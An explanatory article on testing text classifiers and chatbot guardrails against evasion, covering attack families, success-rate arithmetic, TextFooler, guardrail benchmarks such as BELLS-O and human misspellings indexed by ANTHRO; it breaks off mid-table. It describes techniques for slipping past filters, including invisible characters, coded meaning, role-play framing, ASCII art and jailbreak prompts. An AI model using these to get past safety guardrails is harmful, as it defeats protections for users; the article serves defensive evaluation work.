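# Generated attacks and human red-teaming as tests of text classifiers: what each finds and how well it predicts real evasion

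## Text classifiers, evasion and two ways to test for it

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless. Email providers, social networks and chatbot companies use classifiers to sort more messages than people could read. When a classifier blocks a message, some users rewrite it and try again. If the new version gets the wrong label but readers still understand the intended meaning, the user has evaded the classifier.

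Developers attack their own classifiers to estimate in advance how often this will happen. They can generate attacks with software, for instance an augmentation library, which applies ready-made changes such as typos, synonyms or paraphrases to turn one text into many. They can also use human red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, usually while watching its responses. Software costs far less per attack. Whether it predicts what real users will do is an empirical question, but the answer also depends on how testers define success and on some simple arithmetic.

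### From text to score to decision

A classifier breaks a text into words or fragments of words, turns these into numbers, and combines the numbers into a score, commonly between 0 and 1, using weights that it learned from labelled examples. The developer of a spam filter must then choose a threshold above which a text counts as spam. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for software developers, gives the example of two emails that score 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the email that scored 0.99 does if the threshold is 0.95.

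Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier blocks, such as a legitimate email sent to the spam folder. A false negative is a bad text that it lets through.

Evading a classifier means deliberately causing a false negative, so the threshold also determines how hard an evader has to work. A spammer whose message scores 0.99 must lower the score by about 0.49 if the threshold is 0.5, but by only about 0.04 if it is 0.95. A figure for resistance to attack therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a filter that blocked every message would resist every attack. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) applies the same reasoning to software that detects attacks, and pairs the attacks' success rate with the rate at which the defence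 flags genuine texts.

### Seven attack families

Attacks can be grouped by how they work. Suppose a film forum uses a classifier to hide spoilers, and a member is determined to reveal that the butler is the murderer.

| Attack family | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Letters, spacing or punctuation within words | "The but1er did it" |
| Word substitution | Single words, for others of similar meaning | "The manservant did it" |
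| Sentence rewriting | The wording of the whole sentence | "The guilty man turns out to be the butler" |
| Encoding or change of language | The alphabet, code or language | "C'est le majordome" |
| Implied or coded meaning | How openly the text states its point | "Never trust a man who polishes silver" |
| Misleading framing | The context around the statement | "A made-up ending for my quiz: the butler did it" |
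| Spreading a request over several messages | Where one message stops and the next begins | "The but", then "ler did", then "it" |

The families overlap in places. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a taxonomy of coded language with eleven main classes, covers both words respelled with digits and ordinary words to which a community has given a second meaning. These are quite different problems for a defender. Normalization, which means cleaning a text before classification, can map the digit in "but1er" back to a letter, but a table of look-alike characters won't help with a paraphrase such as "the man who polishes silver".

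Families also differ in how much of an original text survives. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for a widely used attack library, distinguishes changes to an existing harmless input from inputs designed from scratch to fool a model. The library only changes existing inputs, while a person can also write new ones. According to the page, all the attacks available when it was written substituted words or characters. Those attacks cover little beyond the top two rows of the table.

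### What counts as a success

An attack is valid if people judge that the text still has its intended label. Without this condition, attacking a classifier would be trivial. As *Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out, software could "attack" a classifier of film reviews by replacing "amazing" with "awful". The classifier would then correctly change its output from positive to negative.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and the figure depends heavily on which inputs are in the denominator. TextAttack describes a run on 200 film reviews. The classifier mislabelled 43 of them before any attack, so the software attacked the remaining 157 and succeeded on 128. That is 81.5% of the attacked reviews, but 64% of all 200. Including the 43 original errors, the classifier mislabelled 171 of the 200 reviews, or 85.5%.

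Suppose, with invented figures, that readers check the 128 successes and find that 48 no longer express the original opinion. That leaves 80 valid successes, and the success rate falls to 51% of all 157 attacked inputs. A tester who also removes the 48 invalid texts from the denominator will report 80 out of 109, or 73%.

Real corrections can be larger than this. In the survey reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults labelled texts as positive or negative. They gave the intended label to 72% of the generated attacks and 89% of the originals, and for two of the nine attack methods their answers were close to chance. For one test on a large language model, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports a success rate of 94.9% by the usual count and 6% after excluding attacks that changed the true label and attacks that a detector caught.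 Excluding invalid attacks can even reverse a ranking. *AtomEval* (2026) examines rewritten claims meant to fool fact-checking models. Rewrites by the small model Mistral-7B succeeded 90% of the time on the raw count but only 15% once invalid rewrites were excluded, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 on the stricter count.

How much to deduct depends on how validity is defined, though. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tightened the rules for two synonym-swapping attacks and found that success fell by more than 70 percentage points, but their rules protected grammar as well as meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) gives an even harsher estimate, that 96% to 99% of successful synonym attacks are invalid, but it treats each word change as independent and requires every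 one to preserve meaning. Spam that gets past a filter can work even if it is ungrammatical, as long as readers understand it, so the relevant test for a filter in use is whether people would still give the text the same label.

The measured success rate also depends on whether it is counted per try or per spoiler. If each new variant of a spoiler has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, a member who makes n independent tries has a 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n chance of posting the spoiler at least once. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that this chance is 98% for 392 tries, the number used in one published attack on a chatbot. They also sent a chatbot unaltered harmful requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. A typical text classifier returns the same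 score for the same text, so an evader needs a new variant each time, but more tries still raise the at-least-once rate.

Finally, somebody or something has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and those judgments contain errors. Write α for the true success rate. The rate that a tester can expect to report is then

reported rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)),

where the two rates describe the judge: how often it recognizes a real success, and how often it mistakes a failure for one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge's mistakes lean in different directions, the reported rates come out at 46% and 60%. With software as the judge, a gap of that size between two attack methods may say nothing about the attacks.

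### Who does the attacking, and why

In human red-teaming, a company may pay annotators to write texts that try to fool a live model. It may also use experts, including security professionals, linguists, doctors or its own staff. Organizers may run a contest in which teams compete for a prize, or a public challenge where anyone can try to break a system, sometimes with a bounty for each success.

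How red-teamers are paid affects the attacks they produce. Annotators on a fixed fee earn the same for a dull attempt as for an ingenious one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sketches how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, warns that red-teamers may be under-motivated or grow bored and stop looking for new attacks. Its hypothetical developer therefore pays contractors a wage plus a bonus, and pays members of the public only for requests they get fulfilled. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that employees may have conflicting incentives, since the system they are attacking belongs to their employer.

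Contests create yet another set of incentives. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (2022) describes one for question-answering systems in which each team submitted 100 official questions and the team with the highest validated error rate won. This scoring rewards questions that both fool the model and survive checking, but it gives teams no reason to imitate the mistakes or tricks of ordinary users.

Feedback varies as much as money does. Dynabench, a web platform for collecting attacks on language models, gives attackers a lot of it. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) report in *Dynabench* that annotators immediately see the model's prediction and its probabilities, and can inspect which words drove the result. Other people then verify the examples. In an early project at the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, the crowdworkers who probed the chatbot also assessed its answers for harm. Users of a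 deployed filter commonly learn only whether their message appeared.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 human red-teaming exercises. They lasted from half an hour to two weeks, and pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. The paper's main point is that the organizers' instructions largely determine what an exercise can find, so a low number of failures partly reflects the instructions. For example, one exercise capped messages at 30 words, which leaves little room for elaborate misleading framing.

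These red-teamers are not real evaders. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) observe in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* that real attackers make much larger edits than the usual attack-generating software does and learn from one another's successes. Red-teamers can easily make large edits too, but someone working alone for half an hour has neither the time nor the community to learn from other attackers.

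The purpose of the attacks also matters. If the aim is to find failures, one valid success is enough, however unusual the attacker was. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this use to an existence proof and exempt it from most of their criticism. Estimating a failure rate requires attacks that resemble, in kind and proportion, the ones the estimate is about. Testers can't estimate a rate from a set they built by keeping only the target model's failures, because the model scores zero on it by construction. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls absolute scores on such sets meaningless as measures of what a model can do.

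The remaining use is adversarial training, in which developers add attacks with their correct labels to the classifier's training data. An attack is useful for this if training on it improves the classifier's performance against attacks that were not in the training data. According to Sinha and colleagues, an attack's high success rate does not predict that improvement. Developers often use one collection of attacks for more than one of these purposes, which causes problems when someone quotes a number suited to one purpose as evidence for another.

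### The arithmetic of prediction

Predictive value, meaning how well results on one set of attacks forecast results on another, comes down to a weighted sum. Let w be the share of real evasion attempts that belong to a given family, and s the success rate of attempts in that family. Then

real evasion rate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

with the shares adding up to one and every attempt counted in the denominator. A test produces a sum of the same form with its own shares, which the tester chose.

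Suppose a developer tests a classifier with a library that contains three families of attack in equal numbers, and they succeed 10%, 5% and 3% of the time. The developer records the average, 6%. Real evaders use the first family 30% of the time. The other 70% of the time, they use a family that isn't in the library and that gets past the classifier in half of attempts.

| Attack family | Success rate | Share of test | Share of real attempts | Contribution to real rate |
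|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 10% | one third | 30% | 3 points |
| Word substitution | 5% | one third | 0% | 0 points |
| Sentence rewriting | 3% | one third | 0% | 0 points |
| Implied or coded meaning | 50% | none | 70% | 35 points |

The real rate is 38%, more than six times the forecast, though each of the library's measurements was accurate.

More attacks per family would not have fixed the estimate, because the error comes from the choice of families, not from chance. With 100 attacks per family, the 6% average has a sampling error of about 2.7 points either way. With 10,000 per family, that margin shrinks to about 0.3 points, but the estimate is still 32 points from the true rate.

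A family of attacks may also succeed at a different rate in the test than in use. People may misspell words in ways that a library's typo generator does not. If their own character edits succeed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the real rate in the example becomes 41%. That is a small change here, but for a filter whose evaders only misspelled words, the real rate would be twice the rate in the test.

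Real shares can be as lopsided as the invented ones. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of otome games, a genre of romance game, found that community slang and memes accounted for 26% of toxic passages on the Chinese social network Weibo, while homophones and look-alike characters accounted for 5%. A test made up of look-alikes would have concentrated on the rarer habit. But fans also use slang in ordinary conversation, so not every instance is an attempt at evasion, and the figures are shares of toxic text, not rates of successful evasion.

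The shares also change, because attackers move towards what works. On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, the chat filter replaces blocked text with hash marks that players can see. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) followed 94 players whose messages the filter had masked. The players responded by respelling, rewording and, most often, splitting the content across several lines. The researchers picked players whom the filter had already masked repeatedly, so the pattern describes persistent evaders, who are the ones who learn, and not the average user.

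In the worked example, if half of the people using character edits notice that coded language works better and switch to it, the real rate rises from 38% to 44%. If they all switch, it reaches 50%. The classifier has not changed, so the rate measured with the library is still 6%. Repairs can also lead people to switch. If the developer cut the success rate of coded language to 5%, the real rate would be 6.5% if evaders kept using each method in the original proportions. But they would then have reason to go back to character edits, which would move the rate towards 10%. How many switch depends on how much they can see of the classifier's decisions and how much effort they will spend.

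The natural remedy is to match the test's shares to real ones. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urged researchers to approximate actual deployment conditions, in which an attacker is usually present only some of the time. Those conditions are hard to determine. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) finds measurable differences between two standard collections of harmful prompts and 9,089 real chatbot queries, but those queries represent ordinary use. How much the collections differ from real attack traffic remains unknown, because no large public collection of such traffic appears to exist.

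A developer who doesn't know what share of real attempts each family makes up can still put limits on the real evasion rate, provided the report gives a rate for each family instead of one average. If evaders use only the three tested families, and the tested rates hold in use, the real rate must lie between 3% and 10%, whatever the mixture. If a fifth of attempts fall outside those families, and nothing is known about how often they succeed, the upper limit rises to 28%.

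## How software libraries generate test attacks

Augmentation libraries are the simplest attack software because they change text without using the classifier's output. Open-source examples include nlpaug, which changes characters, words or whole sentences, and Meta's AugLy, which alters images, audio and video as well as text. NL-Augmenter is a collection of more than a hundred transformations from many researchers.

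Developers mainly use these libraries to enlarge training data, since a classifier that has seen a sentence with and without typos should cope better with typos later. But the altered copies can also serve as a test. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DETECTRL-X*, reuse augmentation techniques to test detectors of AI-written text, with four kinds of paraphrase and four kinds of character change in eight languages. The character changes cut the F1 score of Binoculars, a well-known detector, from 76 to 46 out of 100. (F1 combines missed texts and false alarms in one number.)

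The library alters texts without using the classifier's output, so a developer can run the same altered texts against several classifiers and compare the results. A search-based attack produces different texts for each classifier because it uses the classifier's score after each change to choose the next one.

### The four parts of a search

TextAttack, the attack library whose documentation supplied the film-review figures above, splits every search into four parts: a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, *TextAttack*, 2020). The table shows how these parts fit together in TextFooler, a widely used attack that swaps words for synonyms.

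| Part | What it settles | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | The classifier's label changes |
| Transformation | Which changes are possible | Swapping a word for one of similar meaning |
| Constraints | Which changes are acceptable | Same part of speech, similar sentence meaning, no changes to words like "the" |
| Search method | What to try, and in what order | The most influential word first |

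Researchers can replace one part of an attack and keep the rest. For example, TextFooler can attack translation software if they give it a different goal function. Developers can also use the transformation and constraints for data augmentation, without the goal function or search method, and TextAttack has a mode for this.

Of the 16 published attacks in the library's first release, twelve swap words, three edit characters and one deletes words.

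### TextFooler on one sentence

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier but can send it any text and read the resulting scores. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "A charming film with a clever ending" a score of 0.96 for "positive". (All the scores in this example are invented.)

TextFooler begins by deleting one word at a time to find out which words matter:

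importance of a word = score with the word − score without it.

Without "charming" the score is 0.70, so that word's importance is 0.26. Without "clever" it is 0.81, so the importance is 0.15. Deleting "ending" or "film" hardly changes the score, and the software skips "a" and "with". If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the other label's score to the word's importance, which ranks the word higher.

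It then looks for replacements for "charming". The software stores each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for synonyms. It selects up to 50 of the nearest words above a minimum similarity, which might include "delightful", "lovely", "quaint" and "charm". A part-of-speech check removes "charm", which is a noun. Another model then compares the meaning of each altered sentence with the original, and the software discards any that differ too much. It sends only the remaining candidates to the classifier.

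| Sentence tried | Score for "positive" | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A delightful film with a clever ending | 0.95 | Still positive |
| A lovely film with a clever ending | 0.93 | Still positive |
| A quaint film with a clever ending | 0.62 | Still positive, but the lowest score, so TextFooler keeps "quaint" |
| A quaint film with a smart ending | 0.58 | Still positive |
| A quaint film with a crafty ending | 0.44 | Now negative, and closest to the original meaning, so TextFooler returns it |
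| A quaint film with a cunning ending | 0.35 | Also negative, but further from the original meaning |

No replacement for "charming" changes the label, so the software keeps the one that lowers the score most and moves on to "clever". Two replacements for that word, "crafty" and "cunning", change the label. The software picks "crafty" because TextFooler selects the most similar replacement among those that change the label, even if another lowers the score more. If it had run out of words to replace before the label changed, the attack would have failed.

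Replacing a single word is sometimes enough to reverse a classifier's output. Morris and colleagues show a real case in which a classifier scored "Perfect performance by the actor" as 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" as 100% negative.

Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack BERT, a language model they had trained to classify short film reviews. BERT's accuracy fell from 86% to 11.5% after TextFooler changed about a sixth of the words. The attack therefore succeeded on 87% of the reviews BERT had originally labelled correctly. It took an average of 166 queries per short review, 1,134 per longer review (about 215 words) and 4,403 per news article.

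Few real evaders could do that, because they usually can't see the classifier's scores, and a person who submitted 166 versions of one comment would probably attract a moderator's attention. TextFooler therefore tests whether a classifier can withstand synonym substitutions by an unusually persistent and well-informed attacker. It doesn't measure how well people would evade the classifier with the same kind of review, or whether training on TextFooler's output helps against them.

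The example also shows how invalid attacks arise. The software has checked a grammatical category and a similarity score, but neither establishes whether "a quaint film with a crafty ending" is still praise. Methods that don't use synonyms also produce invalid attacks. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, hired people to check the output of three attack methods. The annotators accepted only 20% of the attacks based on synonyms, 25.5% of those in which a language model proposed replacements from context, and 31.5% of those based on typos.

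### Average results and worst results

Whether a search is a harsher test than blind changes depends on how testers score the classifier. Chen and colleagues made at least 100 variants of each text, then compared the average share of variants that the classifier gets right with the share of texts for which it gets every variant right.

In a test of the language model RoBERTa at the lightest level of change, the classifier got 90% of the blind variants right on average. The average fell to 72% when the software used the classifier's scores to target influential words. But the classifier got every blind variant right for only 35.5% of texts, compared with 66% for the targeted variants. A likely reason is that the targeted variants repeatedly changed the same few words, while the blind variants spread their changes over the whole text and so gave the classifier more ways to go wrong.

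The same blind test can therefore produce a score of 90% or 35.5%. The average suits a filter whose users make occasional typos. The stricter score is more informative about a determined evader with many tries, though using it still assumes that the evader makes the same kinds of changes as the software.

### What current guardrail tests contain

A guardrail is a classifier that screens the messages going into or out of a chatbot. Developers commonly test guardrails with fixed collections of transformed prompts. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, for example, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small guardrail of the same name for Russian and English. They trained it on eight ways of disguising text and tested it on eight, five of which were the same. The test left out three of the disguises used in training, including invisible characters and digits in place of letters, and added three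 new ones.

They altered harmful and harmless requests alike, about 345 harmful and 450 harmless for each change.

| Change to Russian requests | In the training data? | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
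| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

Across all eight changes, the guardrail missed 12.3% of harmful requests. Informal rewriting succeeded at two and a half times that rate, and of the changes in the table it most resembles what a person might do without any software. The guardrail had not trained on informal rewriting, but that can't fully explain the result, because it had not trained on lower case or capitals either and handled both much better. Unlike those two changes, though, informal rewriting replaces the words.

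A classifier that does well on a transformation from its training data may still miss a close variant. To imitate Russian typed with the keyboard set to English, Oblakov and colleagues replaced each letter with the character on the same key. At first, the training and test versions of this substitution accidentally differed for a handful of letters, and the guardrail missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in that part of the test. After the developers matched the two versions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. They made other changes between the two builds, so the mismatch may not account for the whole gap. They did not try adaptive attacks, in which the attacker would have looked for such variants.

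### What equal shares assume

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 guardrails and general-purpose language models used as filters, covers a wider range of attacks. It puts each of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests through nine kinds of disguise. Encodings and translation into languages with little training data each get one share of the test, while five forms of psychological framing, such as role-play and appeals to authority, split a single share because they were expensive to generate. Removing 74 failed translations left 6,406 prompts.

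Six of the nine equally weighted categories disguise the text itself, including ASCII art, which draws letters with keyboard characters. Anyone who uses the overall detection rate as a forecast therefore assumes that two thirds of real attackers disguise their text in these ways and that only one in nine relies on psychological framing. These proportions also depend on how the testers defined the categories. If they had counted role-play and appeals to authority separately, framing would have had a larger share even if attackers behaved the same way.

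For some systems, a single technique makes a large difference to the measured miss rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a filter, missed 15.6% of the harmful prompts. Nearly two thirds of those misses came from ASCII art, and without it the miss rate would have been about 6%. How well GPT-5.2 filters real attacks therefore depends on how many attackers take the trouble to use ASCII art.

Waibl and colleagues also tested the systems on 1,364 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected from real use. (A jailbreak prompt is one designed to get a chatbot to break its rules.)

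| System | Detection on the equal-share set | Detection on collected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| PIGuard, a dedicated detector | 53.5% | 91.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (larger version), a dedicated detector | about 18% | 93.1% |

GPT-5.2 is well ahead on the equal-share set but last of the three on the collected prompts. PIGuard's results by technique may explain the difference. PIGuard caught 91% of the prompts with psychological framing but only about 6% of those that hid a harmful request among harmless questions, so it would do very well on a collection dominated by role-play.

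The collected prompts may not predict real evasion accurately, because they have been public for years and the detectors may have trained on them or on similar texts. They are also prompts people shared rather than a sample of attempts against a particular guardrail, and BELLS-O includes no real deployment traffic. Equal shares are a sensible way to measure each technique with similar precision, and the results by technique are the most useful part of the benchmark.

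### Ranking scores and fixed cutoffs

Many tests of this kind report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen bad text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. Random scoring gives 0.5, and ranking every bad text above every harmless text gives 1.

A filter in use needs a threshold, and its AUROC can rise even when it catches fewer machine texts. Suppose a detector of AI-written text flags anything that scores 0.7 or higher. Three human texts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and three machine texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the detector catches two of the three machine texts. The machine text scores higher in six of the nine possible machine-human pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Now someone paraphrases the machine texts, and all three score 0.6. Every machine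 text now scores higher than every human text, so AUROC rises to 1, but the detector catches none of them because 0.6 is below the threshold.

In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) ran eleven attacks against nine detectors of AI-written text, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human texts. Paraphrasing raised AUROC for five of the detectors, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have concluded that it improved detection, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the fixed threshold. For Binoculars, AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while detection fell from 74% to 68%.

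The most damaging attacks were character edits. Invisible characters, which take up no space, reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.02 and its detection rate to zero. Ordinary misspellings, also character edits, lowered detection by no more than seven percentage points for any detector, so a single rate for all character edits would hide the difference.

When Shill and Nandi removed the invisible characters from the texts, every detector returned to roughly its original performance. Collapsing extra spaces and mapping look-alike letters back to ordinary ones worked nearly as well, although a much larger table of look-alikes increased false alarms for four of the nine detectors. But replacing words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%, and no cleaning step could restore the original words. If a report doesn't say whether the developer cleaned the text first, its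 results may therefore reflect the cleaning rather than the classifier.

### Attacking both classes

Invisible characters had the opposite effect on a simpler detector, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Its AUROC appeared to rise from 0.75 to nearly 1. The researchers had altered only the machine texts, however, so the detector could do well simply by noticing the alteration. Such a test is one-sided. A two-sided test makes the same changes to both classes:

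one-sided AUROC compares altered machine texts with unaltered human texts;

two-sided AUROC compares altered machine texts with altered human texts.

When both classes were altered, the detector's AUROC was 0.58, little better than guessing, and at the original threshold it flagged 98% of the altered human texts as machine-written. In 22 of the 99 combinations, the attack seemed to improve the detector's AUROC in the one-sided test. In the two-sided test, no attack improved AUROC significantly, and 39 lowered it significantly.

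Guardrails have the same weakness. In BELLS-O, a dedicated detector called LLM Guard flagged every request written in ASCII art, harmful or harmless. Waibl and colleagues found a similar pattern with an outside tool that stacks several small changes in one prompt. The dedicated detectors' median detection rate rose from 59% for single changes to 79% for three or more, but their median false positive rate also rose, from 52% to 77%. The extra changes seem to have made prompts look more suspicious regardless of what they asked for. All the harmful prompts in that test came from ten requests, so the exact figures may not hold for other requests.

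A two-sided test matters more for changes that harmless users often make. Many of them make typos, write in capitals or forget to switch keyboards, so a filter that blocks a quarter of harmless messages typed in the wrong keyboard layout will annoy users. Very few harmless users write requests in ASCII art, so a filter that blocks all of it may stop few harmless messages. Two-sided AUROC gives altered harmless texts full weight however rare they are in practice. Developers need the detection rate and the false positive rate for each kind of change, and a rough idea of how often harmless users make it.

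Paraphrasing results from AI-text detection may not apply to other classifiers. A detector of AI-written text is meant to identify the author, and a human text that a language model has paraphrased arguably has a new one, so flagging it is not clearly a mistake. An insult is still an insult after software rewords it, so paraphrasing tests a toxicity filter differently.

### What software can produce

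The seven attack families differ in how easily a developer can turn them into a reusable transformation.

| Attack family | Augmentation library | Search-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Yes | Yes |
| Word substitution | Yes | Yes, the commonest kind in TextAttack |
| Sentence rewriting | Yes, with a paraphrasing model | Possible, but none of TextAttack's original 16 |
| Encoding or change of language | Yes, by rule or with a translation model | Possible, but none of the original 16 |
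| Implied or coded meaning | Only from a list of known expressions | Only by choosing from such a list |
| Misleading framing | Only from ready-made templates | By choosing or combining templates |
| Spreading a request over several messages | Simple splitting only | Needs software that can hold a conversation |

The kinds of change that suit software best may not be the ones evaders prefer. Chen and colleagues sorted eight kinds of change by who would plausibly make them. They assigned typos, look-alike characters and phonetic spellings to both ordinary users and attackers, and synonyms, other word swaps and changes of syntax to ordinary users alone. They relied on judgment rather than user logs, but if they were right, most of TextAttack's original attacks imitate people who aren't trying to evade anything.

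Implied meaning is hard to automate because a transformation has to work on texts its author has never seen. A rule that swaps letters for digits can be applied without any information about a text's subject. Turning "The butler did it" into "Never trust a man who polishes silver" requires information about what butlers do, and a judgment that readers of a film forum would make the connection. The same hint would not work for a film in which the gardener is the murderer.

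The constraints can also rule out realistic attacks. The two sentences about the butler share no words, so a check on sentence similarity could easily reject the hint even though every reader of the forum would understand it. Loosening the check would let through more sentences whose meaning has changed. Chen and colleagues point out that standard filters can even reject realistic misspellings because the misspelled text looks unnatural.

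Framing has a related problem, because the surrounding story has to suit the request. Ready-made templates avoid this by being vague enough to fit almost any request. Oblakov and colleagues used them to produce about 19,000 training texts. But a classifier can learn to recognize a template, and people can write new ones. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues had a language model invent a scenario in which each request would seem plausible, and then combine the two. This still required clear requests, so they left hate speech, which is mostly statements, out of the jailbreak set.

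Language models make framing much easier to generate, and they can also attempt implied meaning. But using them to write attacks can skew test scores. Waibl and colleagues discovered this problem when a small model from the French company Mistral scored a suspiciously high 97% on BELLS-O's test of plain harmful requests, some of which a modified Mistral model had written. After a different model reworded those requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed. The small model had apparently been picking up on the other Mistral model's writing style, an advantage it would not have against a human attacker.

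## Misspellings that users write to get past toxicity filters

Character edits are the easiest attacks for software to generate, and people make them too, so researchers can compare the two directly by searching old comments for generated misspellings. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports this comparison for three well-known attack programs. It also introduces a fourth, ANTHRO, which takes all its misspellings from text that people had already written.

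The three older programs follow rules. TextBugger imitates typing errors, for example by swapping neighbouring letters ("gabrage" for "garbage"). VIPER puts accents on letters. DeepWordBug, as Le and colleagues used it, replaces letters with look-alike characters. People's misspellings are less regular. People capitalize part of a word to highlight another word inside it ("democRATs"), hyphenate a word into syllables, or repeat a letter any number of times ("diiirty"), so no fixed list can cover every misspelling.

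### An index of words by sound

ANTHRO groups words by sound, because a deliberate misspelling usually still sounds like the original word. Le and colleagues gathered about 18 million texts from nine collections, including Twitter posts, Reddit and news comments, and search queries. They chose collections with plenty of abuse, since people have most reason to disguise abusive words. The grouping produced more than 600,000 misspellings, including many of inoffensive words.

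The index extends Soundex, a system designed to match surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for consonants that sound alike. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO's version also treats a zero as an "o" and "@" as an "a". It can keep the first two letters, which separates words that differ in their first vowel.

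Take "rotten", as in "a rotten film". The software keeps R and O, turns the double "t" into 3 and the "n" into 5, and fills the last place with a zero, which gives RO350. It then looks up every word in the collection with that code and discards those that are too many single-character changes away from "rotten". In their attacks, Le and colleagues allowed one change. If all the words below occurred in the collection, the software would treat them like this:

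| Word | Code | Changes from "rotten" | Accepted as a misspelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotton | RO350 | 1 | Yes |
| r0tten | RO350 | 1 | Yes |
| rottten | RO350 | 1 | Yes |
| rotttten | RO350 | 2 | No, too many changes |
| rotter | RO360 | 1 | No, different consonants |
| rattan | RA350 | 2 | No, different first vowel |

Allowing two changes would recover "rotttten", but for many words it would also return more unrelated ones. Even the strict setting returns some unrelated words. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), a test set built with the same index, notes that ANTHRO treats "maim" and "mam" as misspellings of each other.

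### How many generated misspellings people use

To measure overlap, Le and colleagues had each program generate all the misspellings it could for a list of offensive words. For Reddit, they tested five common words and counted a misspelling as used if at least 50 different commenters had written it. For news sites, they tested more than 3,000 words and checked whether each misspelling appeared anywhere in 34 million comments.

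| Program | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (about 11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of about 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of about 19,000) |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (about 16,000 of 29,000) |

The Reddit figures are higher partly because the search covered billions of comments and partly because people disguise those five words so often. VIPER and DeepWordBug did badly in both places.

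ANTHRO has an advantage because it was built from human text, some of it from Reddit and news sites, so its figures are more useful as an upper limit for the other programs. People had written ANTHRO's misspellings somewhere, yet 44% of them did not appear in 34 million news comments. A misspelling's absence from a large collection is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it. It is fairer to compare TextBugger's 7.1% with ANTHRO's 55.7% than with 100%, though TextBugger's rate is still only about an eighth of ANTHRO's.

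The test measures the share of generated misspellings that people use, but not the share of people's misspellings that a program can generate. A program that produced a single very common misspelling would score 100% and miss all the others. TextBugger's 11,000 matches are not far short of ANTHRO's 16,000, but TextBugger also generated about 141,000 misspellings that did not appear in the comments. A match may also be a coincidence. For example, TextBugger can turn "dumb" into "dub", which people write when they mean something else.

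### High success rates for misspellings that hardly anyone uses

Le and colleagues then used the four programs to attack classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. Each program looked for the misspellings that most lowered the classifier's score, much as TextFooler does with synonyms. The table shows success rates against classifiers based on the language model RoBERTa, averaged over the three tasks. The success rate is the share of abusive texts labelled correctly before the attack that the classifier mislabelled after it. Each column adds a cleaning step to the one before.

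| Program | No cleaning | Accents removed | Look-alikes mapped to letters | Spelling corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | nearly 100% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 44% | 48% | 3% | 2% |
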